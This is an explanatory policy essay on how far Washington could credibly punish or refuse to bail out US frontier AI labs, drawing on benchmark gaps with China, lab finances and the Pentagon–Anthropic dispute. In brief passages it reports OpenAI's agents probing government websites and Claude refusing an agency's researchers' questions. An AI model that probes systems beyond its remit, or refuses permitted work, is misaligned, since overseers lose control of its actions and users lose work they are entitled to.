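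Such different claims can both be accurate because the gap between models varies by test. DeepSeek V4 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released a day apart, both scored 96% on PUMaC, a mathematics contest. On PortBench, a private test that asks a model to rewrite software in another programming language, DeepSeek scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, put the gap between the two countries' top models at around 3%. A small gap in scores can still correspond to a long delay if the tests are too easy to separate the best models.

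Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked only at cyber attacks in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), which tested two Chinese open-weight models, meaning models anyone can download and run. On 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well as American models that were four months older. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, it got as far as a model that was almost seven months older.

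AISI found a narrower gap than the 6 to 10 months it had measured for most of 2025. It said it had probably underestimated the open models slightly because it had not tuned its set-up for them. It also declined to predict whether open models would match the unusually large jump in cyber ability that two American models made in April 2026. A later joint test by AISI and CAISI suggests they had not matched it by the summer. The Decoder reported that Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin on offensive cyber tasks.

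The research group Epoch AI combines more than 50 benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to Epoch AI, every model to top the index since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14. Its separate four-month figure, from May 2026, compares open models with closed ones. That is a slightly different gap, because some Chinese models are closed, including Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, the highest-scoring Chinese model that spring.

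| Who measured, and when | What they compared | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro with American models, five fields | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open models with best closed ones, since January | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro with closed models, cyber only | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 with closed models, cyber only | 6 to 7 months |

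The gap may have grown since. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*, from late November 2026, suggests it could reach nine months. Washington has made it harder for Chinese labs to rent advanced chips abroad, and American labs have got better at preventing distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of another developer's model. The nine-month figure is a forecast and is less reliable than the measurements.

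These methods probably understate America's real lead because they count from public release. OpenAI and Anthropic often use their best models internally for months before releasing them, while Chinese labs seem to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds about two months to the lead for this reason, as a personal estimate.

### Losing one lab

If one American lab shut down, the United States would fall back only to the level of the next-best American lab. OpenAI's GPT-4 led Epoch AI's index for 352 days after its release in March 2023, but no model has led for even 100 days since. From February 2024 to June 2026, 17 models took the top place, and Epoch AI found that they held it for a median of about seven weeks.

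A lab often overtakes its own model, so this does not mean that 17 different labs led, or that the lead passed between companies 17 times. By the scores in Epoch AI's table, OpenAI held the top place from August 2025 to June 2026 except for 23 days, when Google's Gemini 3 Pro did. The turnover figure alone makes the leader look easier to replace than it was.

A better measure from the same scores is the leading lab's margin over the runner-up. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro on 23 April 2026, it scored 161.3, and the best model from any other lab, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, scored 156.3. Epoch AI found that top scores have risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, or 1.25 a month, so OpenAI's five-point lead was equal to about four months of progress. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which scored 161.0 and cut that lead to about a week.

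The table below removes American labs one after another and compares the best that remained in mid-June 2026 with Qwen3.7-Max, which scored 153.2.

| American labs removed | Best remaining American model | Lead over Qwen3.7-Max | In months |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | GPT-5.5 Pro, 161.3 | 8.1 points | 6.5 |
| OpenAI | Claude Fable 5, 161.0 | 7.8 points | 6.2 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 155.1 | 1.9 points | 1.5 |
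| OpenAI, Anthropic and Google | Meta's Muse Spark, 154.6 | 1.4 points | 1.1 |
| All of these and Meta | xAI's Grok 4.3 Beta, 148.9 | 4.3 points behind | 3.4 behind |

The figures in months are rough, because the scores are uncertain by several points either way and Epoch AI counts any increase, however small, as a new leader. The uncertainty in the scores also means the order of the middle rows could easily change. Epoch AI's range for Gemini 3.1 Pro is 152.5 to 163.0, so without OpenAI and Anthropic, America might have kept most of its lead or none of it. On the central estimates, losing OpenAI in June would have barely affected the lead, while losing both OpenAI and Anthropic would have removed most of it.

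These scores also give a crude first estimate of OpenAI's substitutability, the share of its contribution that the other American labs could replace. On 23 April the best Chinese model scored 151.4, which put America 9.9 points ahead. Without OpenAI it would have been 4.9 ahead, so the share was about half. By 9 June it was about 96%. In the worked example, which uses invented costs, officials would impose a six-month cut only if the share was above about 58%, so they would have given way in April and held firm in June.

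The loss from cutting off the leading lab therefore depends on when officials act, and they may be tempted to wait for a better moment. A lab might even time a breach to follow a big release, when it is hardest to replace. But officials who know that a competitor usually catches up within a couple of months can accept a loss that looks large on the first day.

Benchmarks don't measure everything that makes a lab valuable. A competitor with an equally good model still needs enough chips to serve the missing lab's customers. It may also lack the security approvals for classified work, which Anthropic was the only lab doing in early 2026. Replacing that capacity and those approvals can take longer than matching the model, so agencies would probably switch more slowly than benchmark scores suggest.

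In another way, the calculation is too pessimistic, because it treats the lab as gone. A lab that loses government contracts keeps training models with its investors' money and selling them to everyone else. Withdrawing support would come close to removing a lab only if it took away most of the lab's computing power or its permission to sell.

### Stopping several labs at once

If officials had to punish all the leading labs together, none could fill in for another. If every American lab stopped for six months while Chinese labs kept their pace, a seven-month lead would shrink to one month. Amodei argued similarly in his September essay, which Qian quotes, that democracies can slow down by no more than their lead, or Chinese projects will pull ahead.

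Chinese labs might not keep their pace, though. ChinaTalk compares them to cyclists who save energy by riding in a leader's slipstream. They train on the outputs of American models, buy specialised training data once it has become cheaper, and copy methods that American labs have already shown to work. If the American labs stopped, Chinese labs would have less to draw on.

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, has tried to calculate the size of this effect. The top American labs have about 16 times as much computing power as Chinese labs, which by itself should put them about 13 months ahead. The institute estimates that distillation wins back about 6.5 of those months for China, but its evidence is scarce and comes partly from DeepSeek's own experiments with distillation. ChinaTalk thinks the total benefit from following is somewhat larger, since distillation is only one way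 to follow.

The effect of a general slowdown on the American lead therefore depends on its form. If American labs kept developing models but delayed each release by six months for safety tests, Chinese labs would lose about six months of new material to learn from, and ChinaTalk expects the true gap to stay the same or widen. Limits on American labs' computing power would shrink the lead but probably not eliminate it. Both conclusions rest on one author's reasoning about policies nobody has tried.

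The drafting argument is weaker if American labs stop the copying first. Anthropic says its new defences have cut the data harvested by distillers by 90% to 99%, though it expects attackers to find ways round them. If the defences work, China will fall further behind, but a pause will no longer slow it down by depriving it of models to copy. The US would start a pause with a longer lead, but China would close the gap at full speed.

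Cutting off one American lab would do little to slow Chinese labs, which could keep learning from the other American labs. But it would also do little harm to the US position in the rivalry. The case for leniency is therefore strongest when several labs have broken the same condition, as in the "too many to fail" problem among banks.

### What OpenAI's pauses cost

OpenAI halted some of its own work twice in 2026, which offers a partial test of what a lab loses by halting. In August it announced that it had paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning, or training by reward, that prepares its latest models for release. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). In late September, after its agents had probed government websites, the company announced a wider pause on training its most capable models. It would resume only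 once it was confident it had additional safeguards, the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models* (2026).

China did not overtake America in the following weeks. In late November Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, another combined benchmark, with 65 points, while the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 47. According to Tom's Hardware, OpenAI, Google and Meta all scored between the two, so all four American labs, including the one that had paused, were still ahead of every Chinese lab.

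This is weak evidence that halts do little damage. OpenAI paused only part of its work in August, and it kept its staff, chips, customers and government contracts. It also chose when to pause and when to resume, whereas a government penalty might come at the worst moment and last until officials were satisfied. And other American labs kept working, so the pauses can't show how much damage a general halt would do.

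The August pause was also too short for its effect to be visible on a benchmark. At 1.25 points a month, two weeks of lost progress is about 0.6 points on Epoch AI's index, while the uncertainty range for a single model such as GPT-5.5 Pro is about 12 points wide. Any delay would also appear only when OpenAI released the models it had been training, perhaps months later. Meanwhile, Washington was tightening its chip rules, and Artificial Analysis changed its method in a way that lowered some Chinese scores, so a wider gap in November is weak evidence about the effect of the pauses. The pauses do show that a leading lab can stop some of its most important work for safety reasons without an immediate loss to China.

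### If AI speeds up AI research

Small leads may matter much more if AI systems start to do a large part of AI research. A lab with a better model could then use it to build the next one faster, and a delay of a few weeks could grow into a large disadvantage. This is the best argument for Sacks's view that every month counts.

In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 notes that the length of the software tasks AI models can complete, measured by how long they take people, has been doubling about every four months. At that rate, a country seven months ahead has models that can handle tasks about 3.4 times as long. A two-month halt would reduce this to 2.4 times. If AI research sped up enough that the length doubled every two months, a seven-month lead would mean tasks about 11 times as long, and the same halt would reduce that to less than six times.

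Faster research would also make a leading lab harder to replace. A competitor one month behind now has models that can handle tasks about 16% shorter than the leader's. With a two-month doubling time, they would be about 29% shorter. The leader might also pull away from its American competitors as well as from China, since only it would have the best research assistant. The runner-up would then no longer catch up within seven weeks, which would remove the main reason for thinking that one lab is replaceable.

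No such runaway lead appeared in the public scores up to June 2026, when Anthropic nearly caught up with OpenAI. But labs keep their best models in-house for months, so a lead would show up late in those scores. Officials who rely on published benchmarks could believe a lab is easy to replace when it no longer is.

Faster research would help China less than it helped the American leader, at least at first. Researchers need computing power to test new ideas, however quickly an AI system suggests them, and Chinese labs have far less of it. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) found that Anthropic had spent more than ten times as much on computing in a year as the Chinese labs MiniMax and Zhipu combined. If another American lab is close behind the one that officials cut off, it can use the same advantage in computing power.

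Chinese labs also seem to copy most in coding by AI agents, the area that matters most here. In one set of distillation campaigns that Anthropic disclosed, MiniMax accounted for about 13 million of the 16 million exchanges with Anthropic's models and mainly sought this skill. A leading lab that let its best coding models leak would therefore speed up Chinese research along with its own, so officials who care about the race would have a reason to withhold support until the lab fixed its security.

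## Would Washington refuse to rescue a lab that ran out of money?

If one frontier lab went bankrupt while the others were healthy, Washington could probably refuse to rescue it. Refusing would be much harder if the whole AI market crashed.

In one way, a rescue is the easiest support to withhold, because officials only have to do nothing. But a lab's managers may expect help anyway if its failure would hurt lenders, suppliers and America's position against China. That expectation creates moral hazard, which may affect safety as well as spending, because damages claims after a serious accident could also bankrupt a lab.

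### The no-bailout pledge

In November 2025 Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, suggested the government could provide a "backstop" for loans for data centres and chips. A backstop is a promise to repay lenders if the borrower can't, which makes loans cheaper. She soon retracted the idea. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said the government should not bail companies out and that if OpenAI's bets were wrong, "the market, not the government, will deal with it", according to The Decoder.

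David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, responded on social media that "there will be no federal bailout for AI." He wrote that America had at least five major frontier companies and that if one failed, others would take its place. Benchmark scores from 2026 mostly support his claim, though only for the failure of a single lab. Later that month he wrote that a reversal in AI investment would risk a recession and that "we can't afford to go backwards". Campaigners against a bailout now quote that phrase as a sign that he would support one.

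OpenAI had also asked the White House in a letter for "grants, cost-sharing agreements, loans, or loan guarantees" to expand industrial capacity. Altman had discussed guarantees for American chip factories with officials, but said he didn't want them for OpenAI's own data centres. The distinction is reasonable, because helping to build a factory is different from saving a company that has run out of money. Still, a government that has guaranteed a chip factory's loans will lose money if the factory's biggest customers fail, so it has more reason to rescue those customers.

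In early 2026 Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote to OpenAI about the possibility of a bailout. A company's promise not to ask for one offers little assurance, because its managers would have strong reason to break it once money ran short, and officials might offer help without being asked.

Treasury secretary Scott Bessent has since given labs mixed signals. In September 2026 he told them "We cannot absolve you of responsibility" for harm their systems cause, as Pringle (2026) reports in *If AI is going to destroy humanity, Scott Bessent says hyperscalers*. Two months later he said American labs had to keep their lead because "they are our shield" against foreign AI, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi did not discuss Nvidia's Huang* (2026). Neither remark was about bankruptcy, but an official who sees the labs as a shield will find it harder to let one close.

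Washington could also keep its pledge in name while helping labs in less visible ways. In *How Congress's Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout*, Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer (2026) borrow the law professor Cheryl Block's distinction between overt bailouts, in which the government hands over cash or guarantees loans, and covert ones, in which it loosens rules, cuts taxes or shields firms from competition. Their examples of covert bailouts include a permitting bill that the Senate passed in November 2026 and a White House request that agencies limit liability for cyber attacks.

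Calling the permitting bill a rescue stretches the term too far, because the bill would make data centres easier to build but would not pay an insolvent lab's debts. A limit on liability is closer to a rescue, because it could save a lab that would otherwise go bankrupt after an accident. Officials would find it easier to grant than direct funding, since nobody would have to vote to give the lab money.

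### Talks about a government stake

OpenAI and the administration have discussed another kind of tie since 2025, when Altman reportedly proposed giving the government shares in the company. By June 2026 they were discussing a fund that would hold the shares and pay the returns to American citizens. A July report put the stake at 5% (Abdullahi, 2026, *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*). Altman also suggested that other leading labs contribute similar stakes (Mint, 2026, *‘Maybe I should do it’*). No deal had become public by early December.

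Under Senator Bernie Sanders's proposed American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, the largest AI companies would pay a one-time 50% tax in shares, and the government would get voting rights and board seats. Sanders has also told AI companies that they won't be bailed out, according to Charles (2026), in *Adam Schiff Just Sent AI Companies a Pretty Harsh Message*. Doing both would be hard, because the government would own half of any company it refused to save.

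The main precedent is the chip maker Intel. In August 2025 the government agreed to invest $8.9 billion in the company for a stake of about 10%, which made it the largest shareholder. According to IBTimes UK's *Trump Floats US Government Stake in NVIDIA* (2026), $5.7 billion of this was grants that Intel had won but not yet received, and the other $3.2 billion came from an existing defence chip programme. Los Angeles Times' *How a thuggish White House and feckless board led Intel to give* (2026) cites court documents from a shareholder lawsuit showing that the deal followed a blunt threat made on Trump's behalf. Intel was desperate for cash, so it was poorly placed to resist.

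By December 2026 the US government held stakes in 41 companies, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. The count comes from the Cato Institute, a free-market think tank that opposes the stakes. Its analyst Tad DeHaven says Congress approved none of them. Trump has also talked about taking a stake in Nvidia. The White House said he often looks for ways to get taxpayers a return from companies seeking government support, according to NDTV Profit's *'Should Take Seriously'*. A lab that asked this administration for a rescue should therefore expect to give the government shares in return.

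### Would a stake make refusal less believable?

A shareholder loses money when a company fails, so owning part of a lab gives the government a reason to save it. Bolt (2026) argues in *Democrats Accidentally Made the Case for Capitalism on AI Bailouts* that firms will expect a rescue once the government owns part of them. The strength of the effect depends on the size of the stake.

Suppose a lab would be worth $300 billion if it survived and $100 billion if it went bankrupt, and a $40 billion gift would save it (all invented figures). A government that owned 5% of the shares would gain $10 billion from the rescue, and one that owned 50% would gain $100 billion. If money were all that mattered, the government would pay for the rescue only if it owned more than 20%. On these figures, Altman's 5% would hardly change the decision, while Sanders's 50% would reverse it.

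Politics may matter more than the arithmetic. If the fund sent money to every citizen, voters would notice when the payments fell, and they might blame whoever had let the lab fail. Altman's idea of including other labs would reduce this problem, because a failed lab's customers would move to the others and the fund would recover some of its losses. It would not help in a general crash, when all the shares would fall together.

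Ownership could also make the government tougher, because the government could punish the people in charge without closing the lab. In 2009, for example, the Obama administration pushed out General Motors' chief executive and took most of the company's shares. The old shareholders lost almost everything, but the company kept making cars.

A government could dilute a lab's owners in the same way. If existing shares had fallen to a total value of $10 billion and the government paid $40 billion for new ones, it would own 80% of the lab and the old owners 20%. As with Acharya and Yorulmazer's banks, owners who foresaw this would have much less reason to rely on a rescue. But the government does not need to own shares beforehand, since it can demand them as a condition of its help. An earlier stake would therefore add to the pressure for a rescue without adding much to the government's power to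 punish the owners.

A government stake can also bring very little power. The government agreed to be a passive investor in Intel, with no board seat, and to vote with the board on most questions. It has more control over U.S. Steel, where it holds a "golden share" that lets it veto some corporate decisions. A golden share in a lab would give officials some control without exposing public money to the lab's losses, so their threat to refuse a rescue would be more credible than if the government held ordinary shares.

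Recent cases also give little reason to expect this administration to remove managers. Trump called for Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, to resign, but Tan was still in the job when the government took its stake days later. In November 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned over an affair with a woman whom American officials suspected of being a Chinese intelligence asset. The board reinstated him 11 days later, after Trump lobbied it directly, according to Lau and colleagues. Trump said that keeping Huang was essential to America's lead over China. The government evidently did not need shares to influence who ran Nvidia, since it owned none.

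### How close is any lab to running out of money?

OpenAI is the lab most likely to need a rescue, because Google and Meta can pay for AI out of their other businesses and Anthropic is close to breaking even. The OpenAI figures below are unaudited and come from press accounts of an investor presentation and from unnamed sources. Anthropic published its figures while preparing for an initial public offering, and the law penalises false statements in a share offering.

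| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $10 billion | $17 billion |
| Operating loss, same quarter | $10.9 billion | $567 million |
| Cash | On course to use $45 billion in 2026 | Operations brought in $6.6 billion in nine months |
| Latest fundraising | $11 billion of the $20 billion it sought | $81 billion from its share sale |

The quarterly figures come from PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026), and Anthropic's cash flow from Mint's *AI boom replicating a dot-com bubble*. NTV's *Gelir hedefi tutmadı. Çalışanlara yeni talimat* (2026), which relays American press reports, gives OpenAI's cash use and both fundraising totals. On these figures, OpenAI and Anthropic both made operating losses, and OpenAI lost more than a dollar for every dollar of revenue, although Trump's economic adviser Kevin Hassett said that both companies'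 profits were "through the roof".

OpenAI still has plenty of time before it runs out of money. It said it had more than $130 billion on its balance sheet at the end of September. It reportedly expects to use another $40 billion in 2027, which would leave roughly $80 billion at the end of that year even if it raised nothing more. The spending forecast assumes revenue triples to about $105 billion. But annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below the company's internal outlook, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026).

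If revenue stayed at $50 billion through 2027 and costs followed the plan, OpenAI would use about $95 billion in cash that year and run short in early 2028. This is a pessimistic case, because some costs would fall with sales, managers would cut others, and investors who valued the company at $1.25 trillion would probably put in more. The bigger worry is OpenAI's agreement to buy about $750 billion of computing by the end of the decade, or nearly $190 billion a year if it spreads the cost over four years.

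An investment like the $8.9 billion the government put into Intel would not save OpenAI, because it would cover only about ten weeks of the company's current spending. A real rescue would need new money from Congress or emergency lending by the Federal Reserve. This makes refusal more believable, because the White House could not easily pay for a rescue alone.

The strongest pressure for a rescue would come from companies with financial ties to the lab. The International Monetary Fund counted 14 deals since 2023 in which AI companies and their backers put about $300 billion into shares and $650 billion into debt, tied to $1.4 trillion of promised future revenue. Horowitz cites these figures in *The AI boom has a debt problem. Washington has a bailout problem* and explains that companies invest in their own customers, who borrow to buy more computing power, and that these orders then justify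 the next investment. If OpenAI stopped paying, its landlords and suppliers would lose income they need to repay their own debts.

Treasury analysts have warned that AI firms pose a "significant risk" to the economic system, according to a leaked internal report described in Raw Story's *Trump continues pushing for AI despite report warning of its dire risks* (2026). If a lab's failure threatened that system, officials might rescue the lab mainly to protect its lenders. Sacks's argument that other labs would take its place would not address that reason for a rescue.

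### Do investors expect a rescue?

Borrowing costs can show whether lenders expect a government rescue. Economists compare what large and small banks pay to borrow. If a large bank pays less than a small one that is just as risky, lenders probably expect the government to save the large one. Nobody appears to have published a similar comparison for AI labs, and there is no good market price to base one on.

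The nearest evidence comes from companies that supply or finance labs. A credit default swap insures a lender against a borrower's failure to pay, so its price rises with the expected risk of default. *KI-Schulden* (2026), a German market report, puts the annual price in late November at 13.1% of the insured debt for CoreWeave, which rents out computing power, compared with 5.0% for SoftBank, 3.6% for Oracle and 0.9% for Google's parent, Alphabet. CoreWeave's price implied a 68% chance of default, although so few of these contracts trade that a handful of deals can move the price.

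Lenders who were confident of a rescue would not pay 13% a year for insurance. They may still have seen some chance of one, since insuring CoreWeave's debt might otherwise have cost even more. The prices are also weak evidence about OpenAI, which officials might save while letting its suppliers fail.

Trump's intervention at Nvidia is a slightly better test. CoreWeave's shares rose 22% on the day Huang returned, but two days later the cost of insuring CoreWeave's debt was at a record high, according to *Die Aktien feiern, der Kreditmarkt warnt*. Rescues usually protect lenders before shareholders, so the insurance should have become cheaper if investors had taken Trump's support for Nvidia as a promise to save the industry. They probably expected friendlier policy or higher sales instead.

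### Could Congress tie its own hands?

Several groups want Congress to rule out a rescue before anyone asks for one. Sherer's *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*, a report for the anti-monopoly Open Markets Institute, urges policymakers to prepare now to resist demands for a bailout. The People United's *No Bailouts for the AI Billionaires* asks voters to get their representatives to publicly pledge to oppose one.

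Greg Casar (2026), who chairs the House Progressive Caucus, drafted a resolution with Maxine Waters, the senior Democrat on the Financial Services Committee. It would put the House on record against paying for a rescue by any of the means it lists, including emergency Federal Reserve lending, direct investment and debt guarantees. Insolvent AI firms would go through ordinary bankruptcy instead. Bankruptcy need not close a lab, because a court can let a company keep operating while its creditors take it over. Senator Adam Schiff planned a similar resolution in the Senate, according to Political Wire's *Adam Schiff Plans No-AI-Bailouts Resolution* (2026).

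Casar's text only expresses the "sense of the House". It has no legal force, so the Treasury could ignore it. A statute would bind officials, but Trump could veto it. Overriding him takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. Democrats will have about 259 and 56 in January, so they would need many Republicans. Some conservatives also oppose a rescue, including Horowitz and Bolt, who both write for right-wing outlets.

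A later Congress could still repeal the statute, and Congress has done something very similar before. In September 2008 the Treasury used the Exchange Stabilization Fund, a reserve for managing the dollar's value, to guarantee money-market funds. Congress banned that use within weeks, then suspended the ban in March 2020 when markets panicked at the start of the pandemic.

A ban would still give Congress a say. The administration bought its stakes without asking Congress, but under a ban it would need a majority in both houses to vote openly for a rescue. The ban would have to be worded broadly, because an administration may try to use money approved for another purpose. In December 2008, after a rescue for carmakers failed in the Senate, the Bush administration lent General Motors and Chrysler money that Congress had approved for the financial system. Casar's long list of prohibited methods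 is meant to prevent this kind of workaround.

Public pledges work more like the bet made by Schelling's house buyer, who bets a third person that he will not raise his offer. A member of Congress who breaks a pledge risks losing votes instead of money. *An AI Bailout Will Be a 'Which Side Are You On' Moment* (Hauser and Gyauch-Lewis, 2026) argues that the belief that Barack Obama had rescued the bankers and left everyone else to fend for themselves hobbled his presidency. A lab can't easily pay millions of voters to release their representative from a promise, but a falling stock market might persuade them to. On 29 September 2008 the House voted down the bank rescue, and share prices plunged. The House passed a revised version four days later.

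## What did the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic show?

Washington cut off a leading American lab in 2026 despite the rivalry with China. Days after Trump's order to stop using Claude, the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply chain risk while using Claude in a new war with Iran. Officials punished Anthropic for refusing to drop two of its own safety limits, not for breaking a safety condition.

### Two limits

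US intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for military users allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but had always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack people without a human decision. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing these limits, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon gave the company a top-secret clearance while the limits were in force.

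In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on a new military platform, and the Pentagon told Anthropic to replace its restrictions with a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended these, writing that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing and that existing law did not account for what AI could do with data about Americans. In January the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, required a similar clause in every AI contract the department signed.

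The Pentagon said that mass surveillance of Americans was already illegal and that its own policies restricted autonomous weapons, so the contract did not need to mention either. CBS News reported that the Pentagon offered to acknowledge those laws and policies in writing. Anthropic replied that the proposed wording would let the military ignore them.

The two sides disagreed about who could change the rules for military use of Claude, though they may have disagreed little about what the military would do with it. The Pentagon can rewrite its own policy on autonomous weapons, but a contract would have bound it until Anthropic agreed to a change. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said the department would never promise a company in writing that it could not defend itself.

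### Two threats

On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", but said the department had many other suppliers that had never raised such concerns. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and stop it from working with the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners or any other agency. Or he might use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence, to make Anthropic supply Claude without the limits. The account of this second threat comes from Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, who attended the meeting. The government did not dispute it in court, and Hegseth never carried out the threat.

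The threats make little sense together, since one treats Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other treats it as essential. Threatening to compel a supplier also weakens a threat to drop it, because officials who might force a company to keep working for them probably cannot easily do without it. Anthropic had another reason for doubt, since by its account no American company had ever publicly received such a designation.

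Amodei refused on 26 February, saying the company "cannot in good conscience" give the Pentagon what it wanted. The Pentagon contract was a very small part of Anthropic's sales, and the company said that giving up the limits would erode its founding purpose. A lab in that position might refuse even if it were certain of losing the contract, so the refusal doesn't prove that Amodei thought Hegseth was bluffing.

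At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, Trump told every agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, adding, "We don't need it, we don't want it". A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation. He also said that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any business with Anthropic, even work unrelated to defence.

### Replacing Claude

Civilian agencies acted quickly. The government's personnel office blocked Claude the same day, and the Treasury had removed it by the end of the following week. The nuclear security agency within the Energy Department issued stop-work orders.

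On 3 March Hegseth formalized the designation under two laws. Congress passed the first, a provision of Title 10 of the US Code, because it worried about attacks on military computer systems through their suppliers. The second is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA). A Pentagon memo of 5 March gave the department's units 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

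Competitors made it much easier for the Pentagon to exclude Anthropic. On the day of Trump's order, OpenAI announced a deal to replace Claude on the Pentagon's classified systems. Lockheed Martin, the largest American defence contractor, said it would look to other providers and expected "minimal impacts" because it did not depend on any single one, according to Military Times. OpenAI's models also led Epoch AI's combined benchmark at the time, so by that measure the government was not giving up the best models available.

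The military still used Claude in its strikes on Iran, which began the weekend after the order, two sources told CBS News. Trump had threatened Anthropic with civil and criminal consequences if it was unhelpful during the phase-out. The Pentagon was therefore relying on Anthropic in wartime while forbidding its contractors to use it.

That made the withdrawal less disruptive, though it looks inconsistent. In the worked example, officials give way when a lab is hard to replace but carry out the same six-month cut when it is easier to replace. They can make a lab easier to replace by first spending some months moving work to its competitors. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help with the move. By 20 November the military was no longer using Claude for "war activities", Michael told CNBC in an interview quoted in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

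The government was less strict where Anthropic had something unusual to offer. In April the company announced Mythos, a model especially good at finding weaknesses in software, and gave government partners access. Amodei had what the court record calls "productive and constructive" talks about it with senior White House officials. According to news reports cited in the record, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun using Mythos. Michael called the model "a separate national security moment".

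The Mythos episode fits the theory that officials punish a lab when others can replace it and hold back when none can. It isn't a clean test, though, because a court had already blocked the wider federal ban, so civilian agencies could work with Anthropic, and the company was providing some of the help for free.

### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts on 9 March. On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco suspended Trump's order, Hegseth's ban on contractors doing business with Anthropic, and the Title 10 designation. Her injunction still allowed the Pentagon to stop using Claude by ordinary lawful means.

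The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, refused on 8 April to suspend the FASCSA designation. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage the military's supply of AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that the judges still thought the case raised "novel and difficult questions".

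On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim. Title 10 defines a supply chain risk as the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. The Pentagon's own rules required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but its case rested on a four-page memo by Michael, who was also negotiating the contract. In the memo, written three days after Hegseth had announced the result, Michael warned that Anthropic might switch off or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic showed that it had no access to the model once the Pentagon had installed it, and the government's lawyers then argued instead that a future version might contain hidden changes.

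Lin also found the measures were unlawful retaliation for speech. The memo said the company's risk level had risen partly because it was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". On 4 March, a day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the contract, "I think we are very close here". Lin thought Michael was unlikely to have written this to a company he believed might sabotage American forces.

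The D.C. Circuit ruled the opposite way on 25 September, by two votes to one. FASCSA covers the risk that someone may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product. Anthropic argued that "manipulate" must mean something hostile, like the other items in the list. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, held that the law required no bad motive. The majority resolved ambiguous wording in the government's favour because national security was at stake, and it asked only whether Hegseth's conclusion was reasonable.

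According to the law firm Steptoe, two facts persuaded the majority: Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had said that a possible military operation would violate its terms. A refusal in the middle of an operation could get people killed. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought FASCSA required the same malicious intent as Title 10. The majority did not dispute Lin's reading of Title 10 or her finding that Anthropic had no such intent.

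Both facts look weaker in Lin's account. The refusals seem to have happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. On the operation, Lin found it undisputed that Amodei had told the Pentagon he did not object to the use in question. The majority could still side with Hegseth because it only needed to find his worry reasonable.

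The courts also disagreed about why Hegseth acted. The majority attributed the designation to the failed contract talks and saw no causal link to Anthropic's public statements. The government had pointed out that Amodei campaigned for AI safety for years without punishment until he rejected the clause. Lin replied that Anthropic had kept the same two limits for two years, also without punishment, until the dispute became public. The refusal and the publicity came within weeks of each other, so timing alone cannot show which one led to the designation, but the wording of the memo supports Lin.

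| Measure | What it would do | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's order | End all federal use of Anthropic's products | Lin blocked it in March and ruled in August that agencies had acted unlawfully |
| Hegseth's post | Stop military contractors doing any business with Anthropic | Lin blocked it in March and ruled that he had no such power |
| Title 10 designation | Keep Anthropic out of national security systems | Lin blocked it in March and ruled it unlawful |
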